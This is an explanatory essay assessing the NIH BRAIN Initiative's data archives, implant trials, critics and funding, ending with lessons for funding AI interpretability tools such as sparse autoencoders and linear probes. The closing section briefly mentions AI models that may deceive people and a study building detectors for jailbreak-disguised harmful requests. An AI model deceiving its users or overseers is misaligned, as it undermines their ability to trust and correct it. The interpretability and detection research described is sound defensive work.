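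The economists also estimated that BRAIN had influenced at least 66% of the brain start-ups' patents, but this figure deserves less trust. They identified those patents with a language model trained to tell BRAIN-funded papers from neuroscience papers published before the programme began. Because the two sets of papers differ in age as well as funding, the model may have learned partly to recognise recent neuroscience, whoever paid for it.

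### What makes the data hard to use

BRAIN's nine data repositories held nearly 12 petabytes (12 million gigabytes) by August 2025, according to the programme's road map, *Inventing the Future* (NIH BRAIN Initiative, 2025). Each specialises in one kind of data, such as gene activity, electrical recordings or human scans.

Suppose a researcher suspects that one type of cell behaves differently in animals that learn slowly. The evidence might already exist, with data on the cell's genes in one archive, data on its connections in a second and recordings from learning animals in a third. But the archives describe brain regions and cell types in different ways and have different rules for access. The researcher would have to work out by hand which entries refer to the same thing, and may never learn that the recordings exist. NIH's planners write that such relationships "remain undiscoverable"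 while the archives are disconnected, and that scientists spend more time preparing data than doing science with them.

Funding is also a worry, because a database needs upkeep for as long as people use it, but research grants end. BRAIN gives its archives renewable five-year grants, which the developers of one archive, OpenNeuro, welcomed as a clear improvement on the usual three years. The road map still lists uncertainty about long-term maintenance among the unsolved problems.

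Even a single dataset in a standard format can be hard for outsiders to interpret. Many laboratories save recordings in Neurodata Without Borders, a format that BRAIN's DANDI archive uses for electrical recordings and calcium imaging. The format has a set place for information about each trial of an experiment, but the laboratory chooses the column names. An outsider who finds a column called "trial outcome" has to work out what the experimenters counted as a success and whether they included trials that the animal ignored.

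Zhang and Branson (2026), in *Neurodata Without Boredom*, tested how hard it is to reuse published data by giving the job to AI coding agents. They gave two agents the text, data and code of eight recent papers with large recordings from mice. The agents had to convert the recordings to one simple format that a standard program could use to predict what the animal was doing or seeing. Each agent tried each dataset three times, and only 11 of the 48 attempts passed every numerical check. All six attempts on an Allen Institute dataset failed at least one check, although the institute puts far more work into documentation than most laboratories can.

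Some failures were harmless, such as when one agent recorded a time in seconds where the researchers had used minutes. Others would have ruined a study without anyone noticing. In one attempt, the agent averaged the activity over such long intervals that much of its detail disappeared, yet the predictions came out better than with the researchers' own conversion. Newer models did better, but every version tested made errors. AI models have improved again since then, so reusing data is probably getting easier. Still, the experiment shows that interpreting a recording depends heavily on knowledge that stays in the laboratory, and the unified search that NIH plans won't supply that knowledge.

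### How often other researchers reuse the data

The DANDI archive has grown quickly. It holds about 885 terabytes in more than 800 datasets, and total downloads passed 8 petabytes in 2025, according to *A Community Standard Multispecies Cell Atlas of the Basal Ganglia*. Downloads are a poor measure of how much research uses the data, though, because a laboratory may download the same files many times or publish nothing from them.

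In The Transmitter's *Neuroscience's open-data revolution is just getting started*, Benjamin Dichter writes that "comparatively few researchers" take advantage of the DANDI archive and similar collections. He blames a lack of awareness, uncertainty about how to handle the files, and a culture that values collecting new data over analysing old data. Dichter's consulting company has a financial stake in DANDI's success, so he has no obvious reason to play down its use, though the company also gains if more people want help. He and colleagues have since built an AI assistant that guides newcomers through the archive. Magland, Ly and colleagues (2025) tried it on 12 datasets in *Facilitating analysis of open neurophysiology data on the DANDI Archive*, and specialists found the resulting tutorials generally accurate.

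OpenNeuro, an archive that mostly holds human brain scans, has published a count of the papers that reused its data. Markiewicz, Gorgolewski and colleagues (2021), in *The OpenNeuro resource for sharing of neuroscience data*, searched for papers that mentioned the archive and read them to see which had reused its data. They found 165, which drew on 111 of the 604 datasets. The search missed papers that named only the archive's predecessor, and the newest datasets hadn't been online long enough for anyone to publish from them. But a single paper, which tested software for processing scans, used 40 datasets and could account for more than a third of those reused.

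The team also estimated that collecting the reused data again would have cost nearly $21 million, at $1,000 for each of 21,000 scanner visits. This assumes that the researchers would otherwise have paid for the scans, but someone who needed 40 varied datasets to test a program would more likely have tested it on fewer.

Other studies give some idea of how often research data is normally reused. *How are research data referenced?* (2025) found that people who had no part in collecting the data had referred to only 21 datasets in the general repository RADAR. *Measuring research data reuse in scholarly publications using generative artificial intelligence* (2026) started from articles instead, and looked for reuse in 4,475 of them from the publisher PLOS. *EEG biomarkers for neurodegenerative diseases*, a research review, did the same with studies that used electrodes on the scalp to look for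 signs of diseases such as Alzheimer's.

| What the researchers counted | Share with reuse | Source |
|---|---|---|
| OpenNeuro datasets | 18% (111 of 604) | Markiewicz and colleagues |
| RADAR datasets | 1.3% (21 datasets) | *How are research data referenced?* |
| Life science articles in PLOS journals | 37% | *Measuring research data reuse in scholarly publications using generative artificial intelligence* |
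| Scalp electrode studies of neurodegenerative disease | 28% (63 of 226) | *EEG biomarkers for neurodegenerative diseases* |

The first two rows give shares of datasets and the last two give shares of papers, so they can't be compared directly. Together they suggest that reuse is fairly common but concentrated in a small part of the data scientists deposit. OpenNeuro compares well with RADAR, and 23 of the 226 scalp electrode studies used its data, more than used any other public source. That count is useful because it comes from people who don't run the archive.

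Data collected for others to use seem to be reused much more than data that are by-products of studies with their own questions, as most OpenNeuro datasets are. By the end of 2022, outside groups at 50 institutions had written 104 papers or preprints using two of the Allen Institute's surveys of mouse visual cortex, according to *Sharing neurophysiology data from the Allen Brain Observatory*. If this difference holds generally, paying for a few large, well-documented surveys will achieve more than requiring every grant holder to deposit data.

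Reusing public data can also lead to discoveries. When the pandemic closed laboratories, Jordan Farrell, then at Stanford, turned to public Neuropixels recordings from the Allen Institute and University College London. Farrell combined them with later experiments and found that one kind of brief electrical event in the hippocampus occurs when an animal seems to be planning, and another when it attends to its surroundings. The work is a good example of the value of open data, though the data came from institutions that had paid for Neuropixels themselves.

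### Three kinds of implant

Ngai lists implants that help paralysed people to move or communicate, and experimental stimulation for depression, obsessive-compulsive disorder, opioid addiction and several other conditions. He describes the results as proofs of principle that need larger trials. BRAIN supported many of these projects "either directly or during their earlier, formative stages", which could mean anything from paying for a trial to funding an earlier, related experiment. The individual trials involve few patients, and much of the work is older than BRAIN.

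**Speech.** In 2023 surgeons at the University of California, Davis, implanted 256 electrodes in the speech area of the brain of a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling muscles. ALS had made his speech almost impossible to understand. Software learned to turn the activity in this area into text as he tried to talk, and a computer read the text aloud in a voice like his own. The team reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2024 that he could communicate at about 32 words a minute with about 97% accuracy, using a vocabulary of 125,000 words, and that this performance had lasted for more than eight months.

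He was the only participant, but a control group matters less here than in most trials because a placebo effect couldn't produce thousands of correct sentences. One case can't show how many other people would do as well, or how many years the electrodes would last. The work is part of BrainGate, a research programme that first implanted electrodes in a paralysed person in 2004, so the basic approach did not originate with BRAIN. The team named a health office of the US Defense Department first among its funders.

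**Adaptive stimulation.** Standard deep brain stimulation runs continuously, while an adaptive device records brain activity and changes the current in response. *From Discovery to Hope* (Montojo, 2026) presents a trial of adaptive stimulation for essential tremor as BRAIN-supported work. In the trial, published in 2020, three patients spent periods with no stimulation, continuous stimulation and adaptive stimulation over six months. Adaptive stimulation controlled the tremor about as well as continuous stimulation and used less energy. It may spare patients side effects and battery changes, but it is an improvement to an existing treatment rather than a new one.

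The evidence is somewhat better for Parkinson's disease. In a blinded, randomised trial that BRAIN helped to fund at the University of California, San Francisco, four patients spent about half as much time with their most troublesome symptom under adaptive stimulation as under their usual settings. In February 2025 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved an adaptive system from Medtronic for Parkinson's disease, after a company-sponsored trial with 68 participants. This is the clearest case of a treatment related to BRAIN reaching ordinary patients, but BRAIN shares the credit because Medtronic developed the product and, as BRAIN's reviewers wrote in 2019, much of the technology existed before the programme began.

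Nanthia Suthana and colleagues implanted electrodes in the amygdala, a region involved in fear, in people with post-traumatic stress disorder whose severe symptoms had not responded to other treatment. They found a pattern of activity that accompanied distress and programmed the implant to stimulate the amygdala whenever that pattern appeared. After a year, symptoms had fallen by a clinically meaningful amount. Montojo writes that one participant, the former army officer Adam Holbrook, stopped having flashbacks and could again watch fireworks with his family.

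The pilot had two participants and no control group. People usually enter such trials when their symptoms are at their worst, so some would improve anyway. Both men also received a lot of attention and knew they had an implant, which may have affected their symptoms. Montojo acknowledges that the findings need confirmation in larger studies. She heads the Dana Foundation, has worked with BRAIN as a private partner for more than a decade and was arguing for federal funding. She calls Suthana a BRAIN-funded scientist but doesn't say that BRAIN paid for this trial. The implant was a commercial device that the FDA had approved for epilepsy in 2013, before the first BRAIN grants.

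Results from small psychiatric trials call for caution because they may not hold up in larger ones. In 2005, four of the first six people to receive deep brain stimulation for severe depression improved markedly. When a company later tested a similar treatment in 90 patients, 20% of those with the current switched on had responded after six months, compared with 17% of those with it off.

### Whether cures are a fair test

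NIH designed BRAIN to study how circuits work and left particular diseases to its other institutes. By that account, the number of patients cured is a poor measure of its success. A case study by JIIP, a European group that studies innovation policy, uses roughly that measure. It credits BRAIN with papers, technologies and networks, but concludes that its impacts "are yet to be seen" because cures will take several more years. That conclusion doesn't count anything short of a cure as an impact, including tools that hundreds of laboratories now use.

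But it is fair to ask what patients have received, because the programme's leaders cite patients' needs when they ask Congress for money. Ngai writes that BRAIN's mission is to transform what scientists know about the brain and then use that knowledge to find cures. Much of the money came through the 21st Century Cures Act. The 2025 road map opens with the number of Americans who have brain disorders and what those disorders cost the country. It then reports "dramatic success" in treating severe conditions, but trials with three and two patients don't justify that phrase.

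The promise was also that treatments would come from knowledge of circuits. So far, the implants have depended more on better electrodes and software than on explanations of circuits. A speech decoder can learn which patterns of activity go with which sounds without any explanation of how the brain produces speech. Ngai partly credits more precise mapping of circuits in patients, but the cell atlases and wiring maps, on which BRAIN has spent heavily, had no evident part in these trials. Researchers have begun to use the atlases to study how Alzheimer's disease progresses, but any treatment from that work is a long way off.

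Counting cures is the wrong way to judge BRAIN after twelve years of grants, but NIH's leaders made one forecast that outsiders can check. In 2018 Mott and colleagues wrote that BRAIN's tools were expected to "open the door to new FDA-approved drug therapies and devices" within a decade. With two years left, one kind of device that BRAIN and others helped develop has been approved. All the treatments on Ngai's list are also devices, so new drugs look much less likely by 2028.

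## The case that instruments outran questions, and the replies

Some neuroscientists think the speech implants are typical of their field, which they say has acquired remarkable instruments faster than ideas about what to do with them. They disagree about what was missing. John Krakauer and colleagues think it was the study of behaviour, while Gary Marcus and Eve Marder emphasise theory more. Yves Frégnac objects to running brain research like an industry, and others object to central programmes in general.

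### Behaviour

The fullest criticism is *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues, 2017). It starts by distinguishing knowing which cells cause a behaviour from knowing how the brain produces it. If a mouse stops reaching for food when an experimenter silences some cells, the reach depends on those cells, but the experimenter still doesn't know what they compute. Krakauer and colleagues complain that scientists cover this gap with verbs such as "underlies" and "mediates", which sound like explanations but only restate the result.

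Krakauer and colleagues borrow a scheme from the vision scientist David Marr, who separated the problem an animal has to solve, the algorithm (the steps it uses to solve it), and the cells that carry out those steps. Marr thought it much harder to work out the algorithm from the cells than from the problem. He compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying a bird's flight through feathers alone. Krakauer and colleagues therefore want researchers to analyse a behaviour first, propose algorithms for it, and only then look for the cells.

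One of their examples is the barn owl, which has to locate sounds in the dark. A sound from the left reaches the left ear a fraction of a millisecond before the right. In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress proposed a way to turn this difference into a direction. Signals from the two ears travel along nerve fibres to a row of cells, and each cell fires only when both signals arrive together. Let *t*ₗ and *t*ᵣ be the times at which the sound reaches the left and right ears, and *d*ₗ and *d*ᵣ the delays along the fibres from each ear to a particular cell. The cell fires when:

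*t*ₗ + *d*ₗ = *t*ᵣ + *d*ᵣ

If the sound reaches the left ear 0.1 milliseconds early, the cell that fires is the one whose signal from the left ear takes 0.1 milliseconds longer to arrive. The active cell's position in the row therefore corresponds to the sound's direction. Experimenters later found such delays and cells in barn owls. Krakauer and colleagues find it hard to imagine that anyone would have got as far by recording from the owl's brain without Jeffress's idea.

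The example also shows the limits of starting from behaviour. Gerbils solve the same problem with a different algorithm. Researchers had to examine the cells to learn which algorithm each animal uses, because analysing the problem can't reveal it.

Another of their examples is optogenetics, which was useful for studying Parkinson's disease because researchers already had a specific idea to test. Doctors knew that people with Parkinson's move slowly because they lose dopamine, but not why losing dopamine has this effect. Experiments on patients' movements suggested that they had lost some of their unconscious motivation to move fast. Researchers then designed similar experiments for mice and found that using optogenetics to silence certain cells deep in the brain made the animals' movements less vigorous.

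Krakauer and colleagues also use the Brain Activity Map's argument from emergence against it. If circuits have properties that no single neuron shows, then behaviour may have properties that no circuit shows, and scientists would have to study behaviour in its own right. They compare this with flocking. Simulated birds will flock if each follows a few simple rules, such as steering towards the average heading of its neighbours, but nobody could discover those rules by dissecting a bird.

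NIH responded in practice by starting a behaviour programme, Basic Behavioral Quantification and Synchronization, in fiscal 2023. It funds methods for measuring what people and animals do, and what is happening around them, as precisely in time as brain recordings. Bader and colleagues say it is too early to judge the results. They also write that BRAIN's circuit grants had to include behaviour from the beginning. But NIH allowed projects on the "behavior" of a neural system inside the brain, so an applicant could meet the requirement without studying what an animal does.

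Measuring behaviour better is only a partial answer. Krakauer and colleagues warned in 2017 that automated recording of behaviour on a huge scale would not by itself show what a behaviour is for or how it divides into parts. If NIH pays mainly for more detailed video of mice, researchers could end up with more behavioural data but no clear questions to ask of it, which is the problem critics see with neural data.

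Froemke (2026), in *But What Behavior?*, replies more directly that most behaviours have no formal theory like Jeffress's, so the advice to begin with behaviour doesn't help much in choosing one. Froemke also doubts that researchers should insist on natural behaviour, as Krakauer and colleagues do, because it is unclear what is natural for a laboratory mouse or a human. Froemke cites a favourite experiment in which four adults wore moulds in their ears for six weeks. At first they could hardly judge how high up a sound came from, but they gradually relearned how. When the moulds came out, the adults could immediately locate sounds as well as before the experiment, so their brains had kept both the old and the new ways of interpreting what they heard. The moulds were unnatural, but this was a careful study of behaviour, so it counts against the demand for naturalness and not against the main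 argument.

A deeper disagreement is whether psychology can supply the right questions. Buzsáki (2020), in *The Brain–Cognitive Behavior Problem*, objects that words such as "memory" come from everyday psychology and may not match the brain's own divisions. Buzsáki would rather start from the brain and derive the categories from it. David Poeppel, one of Krakauer's co-authors, rejected this "brain first" approach in *Against the Epistemological Primacy of the Hardware* (Poeppel and Adolfi, 2020). If Buzsáki is right, a programme that began with careful analysis of behaviour might have spent years looking for categories that don't exist in the brain.

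The criticism would gain support if researchers had mostly explained circuits where someone had already analysed the behaviour. Most of the cases discussed earlier roughly fit this pattern, though the worm signal map does not. The mouse decision study also suggests that a carefully designed task is not enough to explain a circuit.

Krakauer still holds the view but states it more mildly. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Jim Rutt, *EP 339 John Krakauer on Why Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, Krakauer called a connectome "a great thing to have", as a library to consult once a researcher has a hypothesis, but objected to reading it "like reading tea leaves". Krakauer also said that scientists were getting better at recording from the brain during more natural behaviour. On this version of the argument, BRAIN was right to pay for wiring maps, and the question is how much it should also have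 spent on behaviour.

### Data as an industry

Yves Frégnac, a neuroscientist at France's national research centre, is more concerned with how large projects choose their work. *Big data and the industrialization of neuroscience* (Frégnac, 2017), an article in *Science*, argues that new instruments produce data ever faster, which encourages scientists to design enormous projects to mine it. *Technology is a useful servant but a dangerous master* (2017), a post on neuroscientist Yehezkel Ben-Ari's blog, quotes Frégnac's complaint of "an overflow of data without definite strategies to convert it into knowledge". Frégnac thought breakthroughs come more often from unpredictable breaks with existing practice than from industrial methods. In a French version of the article, *“Big Data” and Industrialisation of Neurosciences* (2018), he warned of a "techno-science" bubble that would grow at the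 expense of smaller projects guided by theory.

Frégnac's main target was the Human Brain Project, a ten-year European programme that aimed to simulate a human brain and cost about a billion euros. He took part in its first phase. In *Flagship Afterthoughts* (2023), he writes that the project planned to spend as much on administration as on theoretical neuroscience. He also says that rival programmes elsewhere were "more technically targeted" and "more experimentally focused" from the start, which suggests that his criticism applies less to BRAIN.

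The same essay compares the Human Brain Project with a European programme of similar size on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick. The graphene programme delivered 60–70% of the applications it had promised, which Frégnac attributes mainly to its purely technological aims and industrial organisation. This supports BRAIN's case by suggesting that a large, centrally planned programme can be a good way to build things. It also fits the 2019 review, which described new capabilities as having outpaced explanations.

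Supporters of large-scale data collection reply that nobody can foresee what a good collection will make possible. Dehghani (2024) cites the protein sequences and structures that biologists have systematically gathered over the past half century. These data later led to breakthroughs that were unthinkable when the work began, such as AI that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. Dehghani expects the same to happen in neuroscience.

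This is a good argument for keeping and sharing data, but neuroscience is in a weaker position than protein research was. Protein researchers had a well-defined question, and each structure they measured in the laboratory was a correct answer that a computer could learn from. A recording from a mouse's brain doesn't come with a correct explanation. Researchers can train a model to predict the next recording, but they may not understand the model any better than they understand the brain.

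Some neuroscientists want to go further in this direction. An article in The Transmitter's *The big picture* argues that researchers must train large models on vast amounts of data to gain insight into complex brain activity. Its title refers to "the bitter lesson", a phrase from AI research for the finding that general methods with more computing power tend to beat methods built on human insight. If this also holds for explaining brains, Frégnac was wrong about where new ideas would come from, though the lesson is easier to believe for prediction than for explanation.

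To show that data collection had taken over BRAIN, Frégnac would need evidence that scientists chose questions to suit the instruments. Bader and colleagues say that investigators proposed the topics of BRAIN's circuit grants themselves and that other scientists judged them on merit. But after the first round of applications for theory grants, NIH added a rule that the results had to include knowledge about single cells at time scales of less than a second. NIH wanted to keep the grants focused on how circuits work, but the rule would have put off a theorist with an idea about how whole brain regions interact over minutes. It also matched the level at which BRAIN's new instruments worked, so in at least this case the choice of tools probably limited which theories were pursued. A wider study of how laboratories' questions changed after they adopted new tools is hard to find.

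Frégnac still held his view in 2023, when he wrote that the technologies had "progressed remarkably" but that the driving concepts of brain science remained "largely unchanged".

### Theory

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, published *The Trouble With Brain Science* (The New York Times, 2014) a month after the first working group delivered BRAIN 2025. According to *The conceptual chasm between neuroscience and psychology* (2014), a physics blog, the article responded to the row over the Human Brain Project but also discussed BRAIN. Marcus described neuroscience and psychology as having "two separate languages", with no theory for translating between them. In the short essay *Big Data* (2014), he accepted that most fields would benefit from large, carefully collected datasets but said that scientists should stop pretending such data are magic.

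One of Marcus's examples also counts against theorists. *The “two separate languages” of neuroscience and psychology* (2014) quotes him as writing that no overarching theory could have predicted that the cerebellum, which helps with timing and movement, has vastly more neurons than the prefrontal cortex. Evolution solved each problem with whatever was available, so brains are full of historical accidents. If that is right, scientists have to collect many of the facts before they can have a good theory. A recent statement by Marcus on BRAIN is hard to find.

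Eve Marder's doubts carry more weight because she had served on the group that wrote BRAIN 2025. In *Understanding Brains* (Marder, 2015), she looks forward to the new instruments with "tremendous excitement and serious trepidation". She argues that even tiny circuits are hard to interpret, and that more data can make it easier to go wrong. She doesn't attack BRAIN in the essay or say that theory must come first.

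In the early 1980s, Marder and Judith Eisen studied three types of lobster neuron that help produce a rhythm in the digestive system. They realised to their "horror" that nine wiring diagrams fitted their recordings. Some of the cells were joined by electrical synapses, so signals could travel between two cells by more than one route. Eisen and Marder found the right diagram by using light to knock out single neurons or pairs and seeing what changed.

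Even the right wiring diagram would not have been enough. In a later computer model of five neurons, Marder's group found three different mechanisms that changed the circuit's activity in almost the same way. Marder concludes that a connectome is necessary but only a starting point, and expects circuits with more routes through them to be harder to understand.

Marder also worried that many scientists use software whose assumptions they don't understand. When she first saw a chemical messenger in a stained crab ganglion, the finding was visible in the image, but findings from thousands of cells appear only after heavy statistical processing. Theory could help, but she thought many experimenters would struggle to name a model that had influenced the design of their experiments. She was just as critical of theorists who ignore biology, and thought a model that copied every detail of the brain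 would be as hard to understand as the brain itself and would also be wrong.

Marder has kept to this view. A later essay, *Charismatic and Visionary Leaders*, says that much of the work under BRAIN still faces the problem of making sense of large numbers of neurons when each is complicated and variable. In 2023 she wrote that common sense is "too often lost" as scientists grapple with new technologies and large datasets.

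The best-known reply, *Blending computational and experimental neuroscience* (Churchland and Sejnowski, 2016), was co-written by another member of the working group. Churchland and Sejnowski call the complaint that neuroscience is rich in data and poor in theory "half right". They agree that the field is poor in theory, but argue that it also had very little data on networks of neurons, and that this held theorists back because many theories fitted what little there was. They hoped that artificial neural networks would supply some of the missing ideas. *Computational neuroscience*, a 2020 article, similarly argues that the most detailed models had covered only local circuits, and that new data on wiring and activity across the brain would push theorists to build larger ones.

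If a lack of data was holding theorists back, some theories should have gone untested for years and then passed or failed once the instruments arrived. The ring model of the fly's compass is one such case, and Marder's work on the lobster is another. Eisen and Marder already had nine candidate circuits and needed a way to remove chosen cells. Recording the same cells for longer would probably not have helped.

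If a lack of theory was the obstacle, there should be large datasets that don't help researchers choose between explanations because few explanations exist. The recordings of a million neurons in mouse cortex are close to an example, and BRAIN's reviewers described the same difficulty in 2019.

Both sides therefore seem right about different parts of the brain. In small or well-studied circuits, researchers had rival models and needed better instruments to test them. In much of the cortex, they lacked such models. BRAIN spent heavily on recordings of the cortex, so a larger theory budget would probably have helped most there.

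### Large programmes and small laboratories

*Five suggestions for substantial NIH reforms* names BRAIN and the Cancer Moonshot among the special initiatives that people inside and outside NIH want to maintain or expand. The article calls for less direction from the top and more support for projects that scientists propose themselves. It argues that scientists will propose new treatments on their own when the science is ready. Its example of a bad initiative is a set of hasty calls for Alzheimer's research, issued after Congress provided a large funding increase that the author doubted the field could use well. Ben-Ari's blog post makes the related charge that "megascience" uses up the money for other approaches.

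BRAIN 2025 tried to prevent this by asking for money on top of NIH's other neuroscience funding. Bader and colleagues' figures suggest that BRAIN did not visibly reduce that other funding. NIH's spending on similar research outside BRAIN grew by an average of 4.2% a year, which would add up to about 50% over a decade, before adjusting for inflation. But this category also includes molecular biology and research on diseases, so small laboratories that study healthy circuits could have lost funding without much effect on the total. The figures also can't show how fast other funding would have grown without BRAIN.

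Small projects received 47% of the BRAIN circuit money that NIH divided between small projects and teams from 2014 to 2023. But some of these projects involved several laboratories, so single investigators received a smaller share.

| Type of grant | Number of grants | Total cost | Median papers per $1 million | Median citations per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRAIN small project, exploratory | 60 | $36.4m | 1 | 1 |
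| BRAIN small project, five years | 137 | $312.2m | 2 | 14 |
| BRAIN team, exploratory | 40 | $118.7m | 3 | 38 |
| BRAIN team, five years | 22 | $280.7m | 2 | 195 |
| Ordinary NIH grant | 127 compared | not given | 5 | 117 |

The table partly supports both sides. Ordinary grants, which critics of central programmes prefer, produced more papers per dollar than any of the BRAIN grants shown, but the large team grants earned the most citations per dollar. BRAIN's small projects did worst on citations, though some were unfinished.

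Teams also found it easier to stay in the programme. Bader and colleagues report that 59% of exploratory team grants led to a larger BRAIN team grant, compared with 13% of exploratory small projects. They describe the small grants as cheap and risky, so NIH partly intended a low rate. A small laboratory with a promising first result still had poor odds of getting further BRAIN money.

These figures cover only circuit research. Team circuit grants made up 19% of all BRAIN spending in 2023, but much of the rest went to atlases, wiring maps and instruments, often at large centres. The share of BRAIN's total budget that went to single investigators is hard to find.

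The programme's effect on people's careers is also unclear. In *From connectomes to projectomes*, the neuroscientist Clay Reid describes the launch meeting of about 200 people for BRAIN's newest cell atlas projects. He says young scientists could join these consortia if they had the right technique and a strong record, but "it's still the 1%".

The criticism would be much stronger if other neuroscience funding had fallen as BRAIN grew, or if laboratories had come to study a narrower range of topics. NIH's broad figures show no such fall in funding up to 2023, and a good measurement of the range of topics is hard to find. The risk may be greater now that the Cures Act money has run out, because any increase for BRAIN has to come from the same annual budget as NIH's other grants. A 2026 article, *Progress and ongoing conceptual challenges “on the way to integrative human neuroscience”*, warns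 of a divide between small projects that test hypotheses and large consortia, whose aims depend more on non-scientific arguments.

### What expert argument can establish

A good argument can show that an inference is unsafe without anyone having to run a rival programme. Marder's lobster circuit, for example, is enough to refute the idea that recordings always reveal the wiring. Arguments can also identify evidence to look for, such as theories that could not be tested for lack of data.

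But no argument of this kind can show that a different plan would have done better. *The Beauty and the Beast*, a 2021 essay about the leadership of Europe's brain projects, says "there is no way to know what would have happened otherwise". Both sides also choose their examples with hindsight. Krakauer and colleagues describe four lines of research in which studying behaviour proved useful, but don't count the behavioural studies that didn't, and those who cite protein structures leave out the databases that hardly anyone uses.

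Published opinions may also be a poor guide to what neuroscientists think. After the 2013 announcement, Larry Swanson, then president of the Society for Neuroscience, asked colleagues to limit their public criticism. *Big data, open science and the brain* quotes his warning that they might "risk smothering the initiative before it gets started". Many relied on NIH funding, so their silence doesn't prove they agreed. The critics have interests too, because those who study behaviour or theory would benefit if NIH spent more on that work.

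Bargmann, Newsome and Yuste, who helped found the programme, appear to have said little in public about these criticisms in 2025 or 2026. The nearest thing to an official defence is the evaluation by Bader and colleagues, who work for NIH.

More expert opinion would probably not settle the dispute. Marder and Sejnowski sat on the same working group and heard the same evidence, yet within about two years they published quite different accounts of what was holding the field back. NIH could have learned more by funding some teams to analyse a behaviour before recording from the brain and similar teams to record first. It could then have compared how well each group predicted what an animal does when an experimenter switches off part of the circuit.

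## What the record suggests for funding AI interpretability tools

Funders of AI research now face a choice much like NIH's in 2014, between better instruments and better questions. Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained AI model's internal parts produce its outputs. Engineers choose a model's structure and training procedure, but training sets the billions of numbers inside it. They therefore don't specify what the model learns (Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). Safety researchers hope that looking inside a model will help them detect whether it deceives people, which its answers may not reveal.

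### How a sparse autoencoder works

When a language model processes a word, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. A single number is hard to interpret because the model seems to use it for several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder converts the list into a much longer one whose entries, called features, are nearly all zero for any given word. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one concept that a person can recognise.

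Suppose the activity **x** is a list of 4,000 numbers and researchers want 64,000 features. A small network calculates the features **f** from **x** and then uses them to rebuild **x**:

**x** ≈ *W* **f** + **b**

Here *W* holds one pattern of activity for each feature, and **b** is a constant. In a common version, training makes this total as small as possible:

(squared error in rebuilding **x**) + *λ* × (sum of the features, none of which can be negative)

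A larger *λ* leaves fewer features active. Researchers label each feature afterwards by looking at the text that activates it, rather than specifying the concepts in advance.

BRAIN's planners used a similar equation to shorten the list of numbers, whereas a sparse autoencoder makes it longer. The idea comes partly from neuroscience. Barez and colleagues trace it to work on sparse coding from the 1990s onwards, including a paper co-written by Terrence Sejnowski, who later sat on BRAIN's first working group.

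### What neuroscientists see in the comparison

Neuroscience and AI interpretability share many methods. One example is the linear probe, a simple classifier that learns to detect one property, such as whether a sentence is true, from a model's activity. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as essentially the same as a standard method for analysing brain scans. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) recommends borrowing more of neuroscience's methods, since both fields study complex systems that perform well but are hard to understand.

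Others warn that the methods will keep their weaknesses when applied to AI. The Transmitter's *Trading places* points out that the number of experiments needed to fully understand a circuit can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Silencing every possible combination of 100 neurons would take 2¹⁰⁰ experiments, or about 10³⁰. The article also describes researchers who changed a model's behaviour by altering one part and wrongly concluded that the part was responsible for that behaviour.

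*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people. The standard analysis at the time found regions that seemed to respond to social emotions. Several interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, can similarly produce plausible explanations of untrained networks, whose settings are random.

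*An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) argues that critics of interpretability are raising problems that cognitive neuroscience has already faced. Two of its four authors, Federico Adolfi and David Poeppel, also wrote the attack on "brain first" research described earlier. *Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ba, 2025) comes closest to a comparison with BRAIN's decade. It says that neural recording improved greatly while a theory linking neural computation to intelligent behaviour "remains elusive".

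Direct comparisons between AI interpretability and the BRAIN Initiative are hard to find, so the funding rules below are inferences from the two records. The comparison is also seriously limited, because BRAIN's premise that discovery depends on which experiments are possible applies much less to artificial networks. As Chris Olah wrote in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), researchers can record every neuron in an artificial network for as many inputs as they like. They can also rerun any experiment.

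### How sparse autoencoders did in practical tests

In 2024 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind was among the main builders of these tools. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues called them an effective way to discover interpretable features and presented a better design. A year later Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same team, reported the results of using the tool for a practical task.

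The task was to detect requests for harmful help, including requests disguised by jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety training. The team trained detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 of unfamiliar kinds. Some of the test examples only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous-sounding text in capital letters. A linear probe, which uses all the numbers in the model's activity, worked better on unfamiliar prompts than a detector built from a few meaningful features. The researchers had expected the reverse because the probe might pick up accidental clues.

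| Detector | Familiar kinds of prompt | Unfamiliar kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| One feature | Could not fit the training examples | Much worse than the probe |
| About 20 features | Good | Distinctly worse than the probe |

A linear probe also did worse when given only the activity rebuilt from the features, which suggests that the sparse autoencoder was discarding useful information. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. The autoencoder did help the team notice that harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, so a detector could have told them apart without detecting harm. The team thought it could probably have found this by other means, given more time.

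Smith and colleagues could not tell why the features failed. The model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept, or the sparse autoencoder may have missed it. They gave sparse autoencoders lower priority because of this result and similar ones from other groups, but they did not call the tools useless.

Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), one of those other groups, compared detectors built from features with logistic regression, a standard linear method, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* The feature-based detectors sometimes did better on a particular dataset but did worse on average in every set of conditions. Adding them to a collection of simpler methods brought no consistent gain. The researchers, who had "really wanted SAEs to win", write in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* that promising results repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong simple method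 to compare against.

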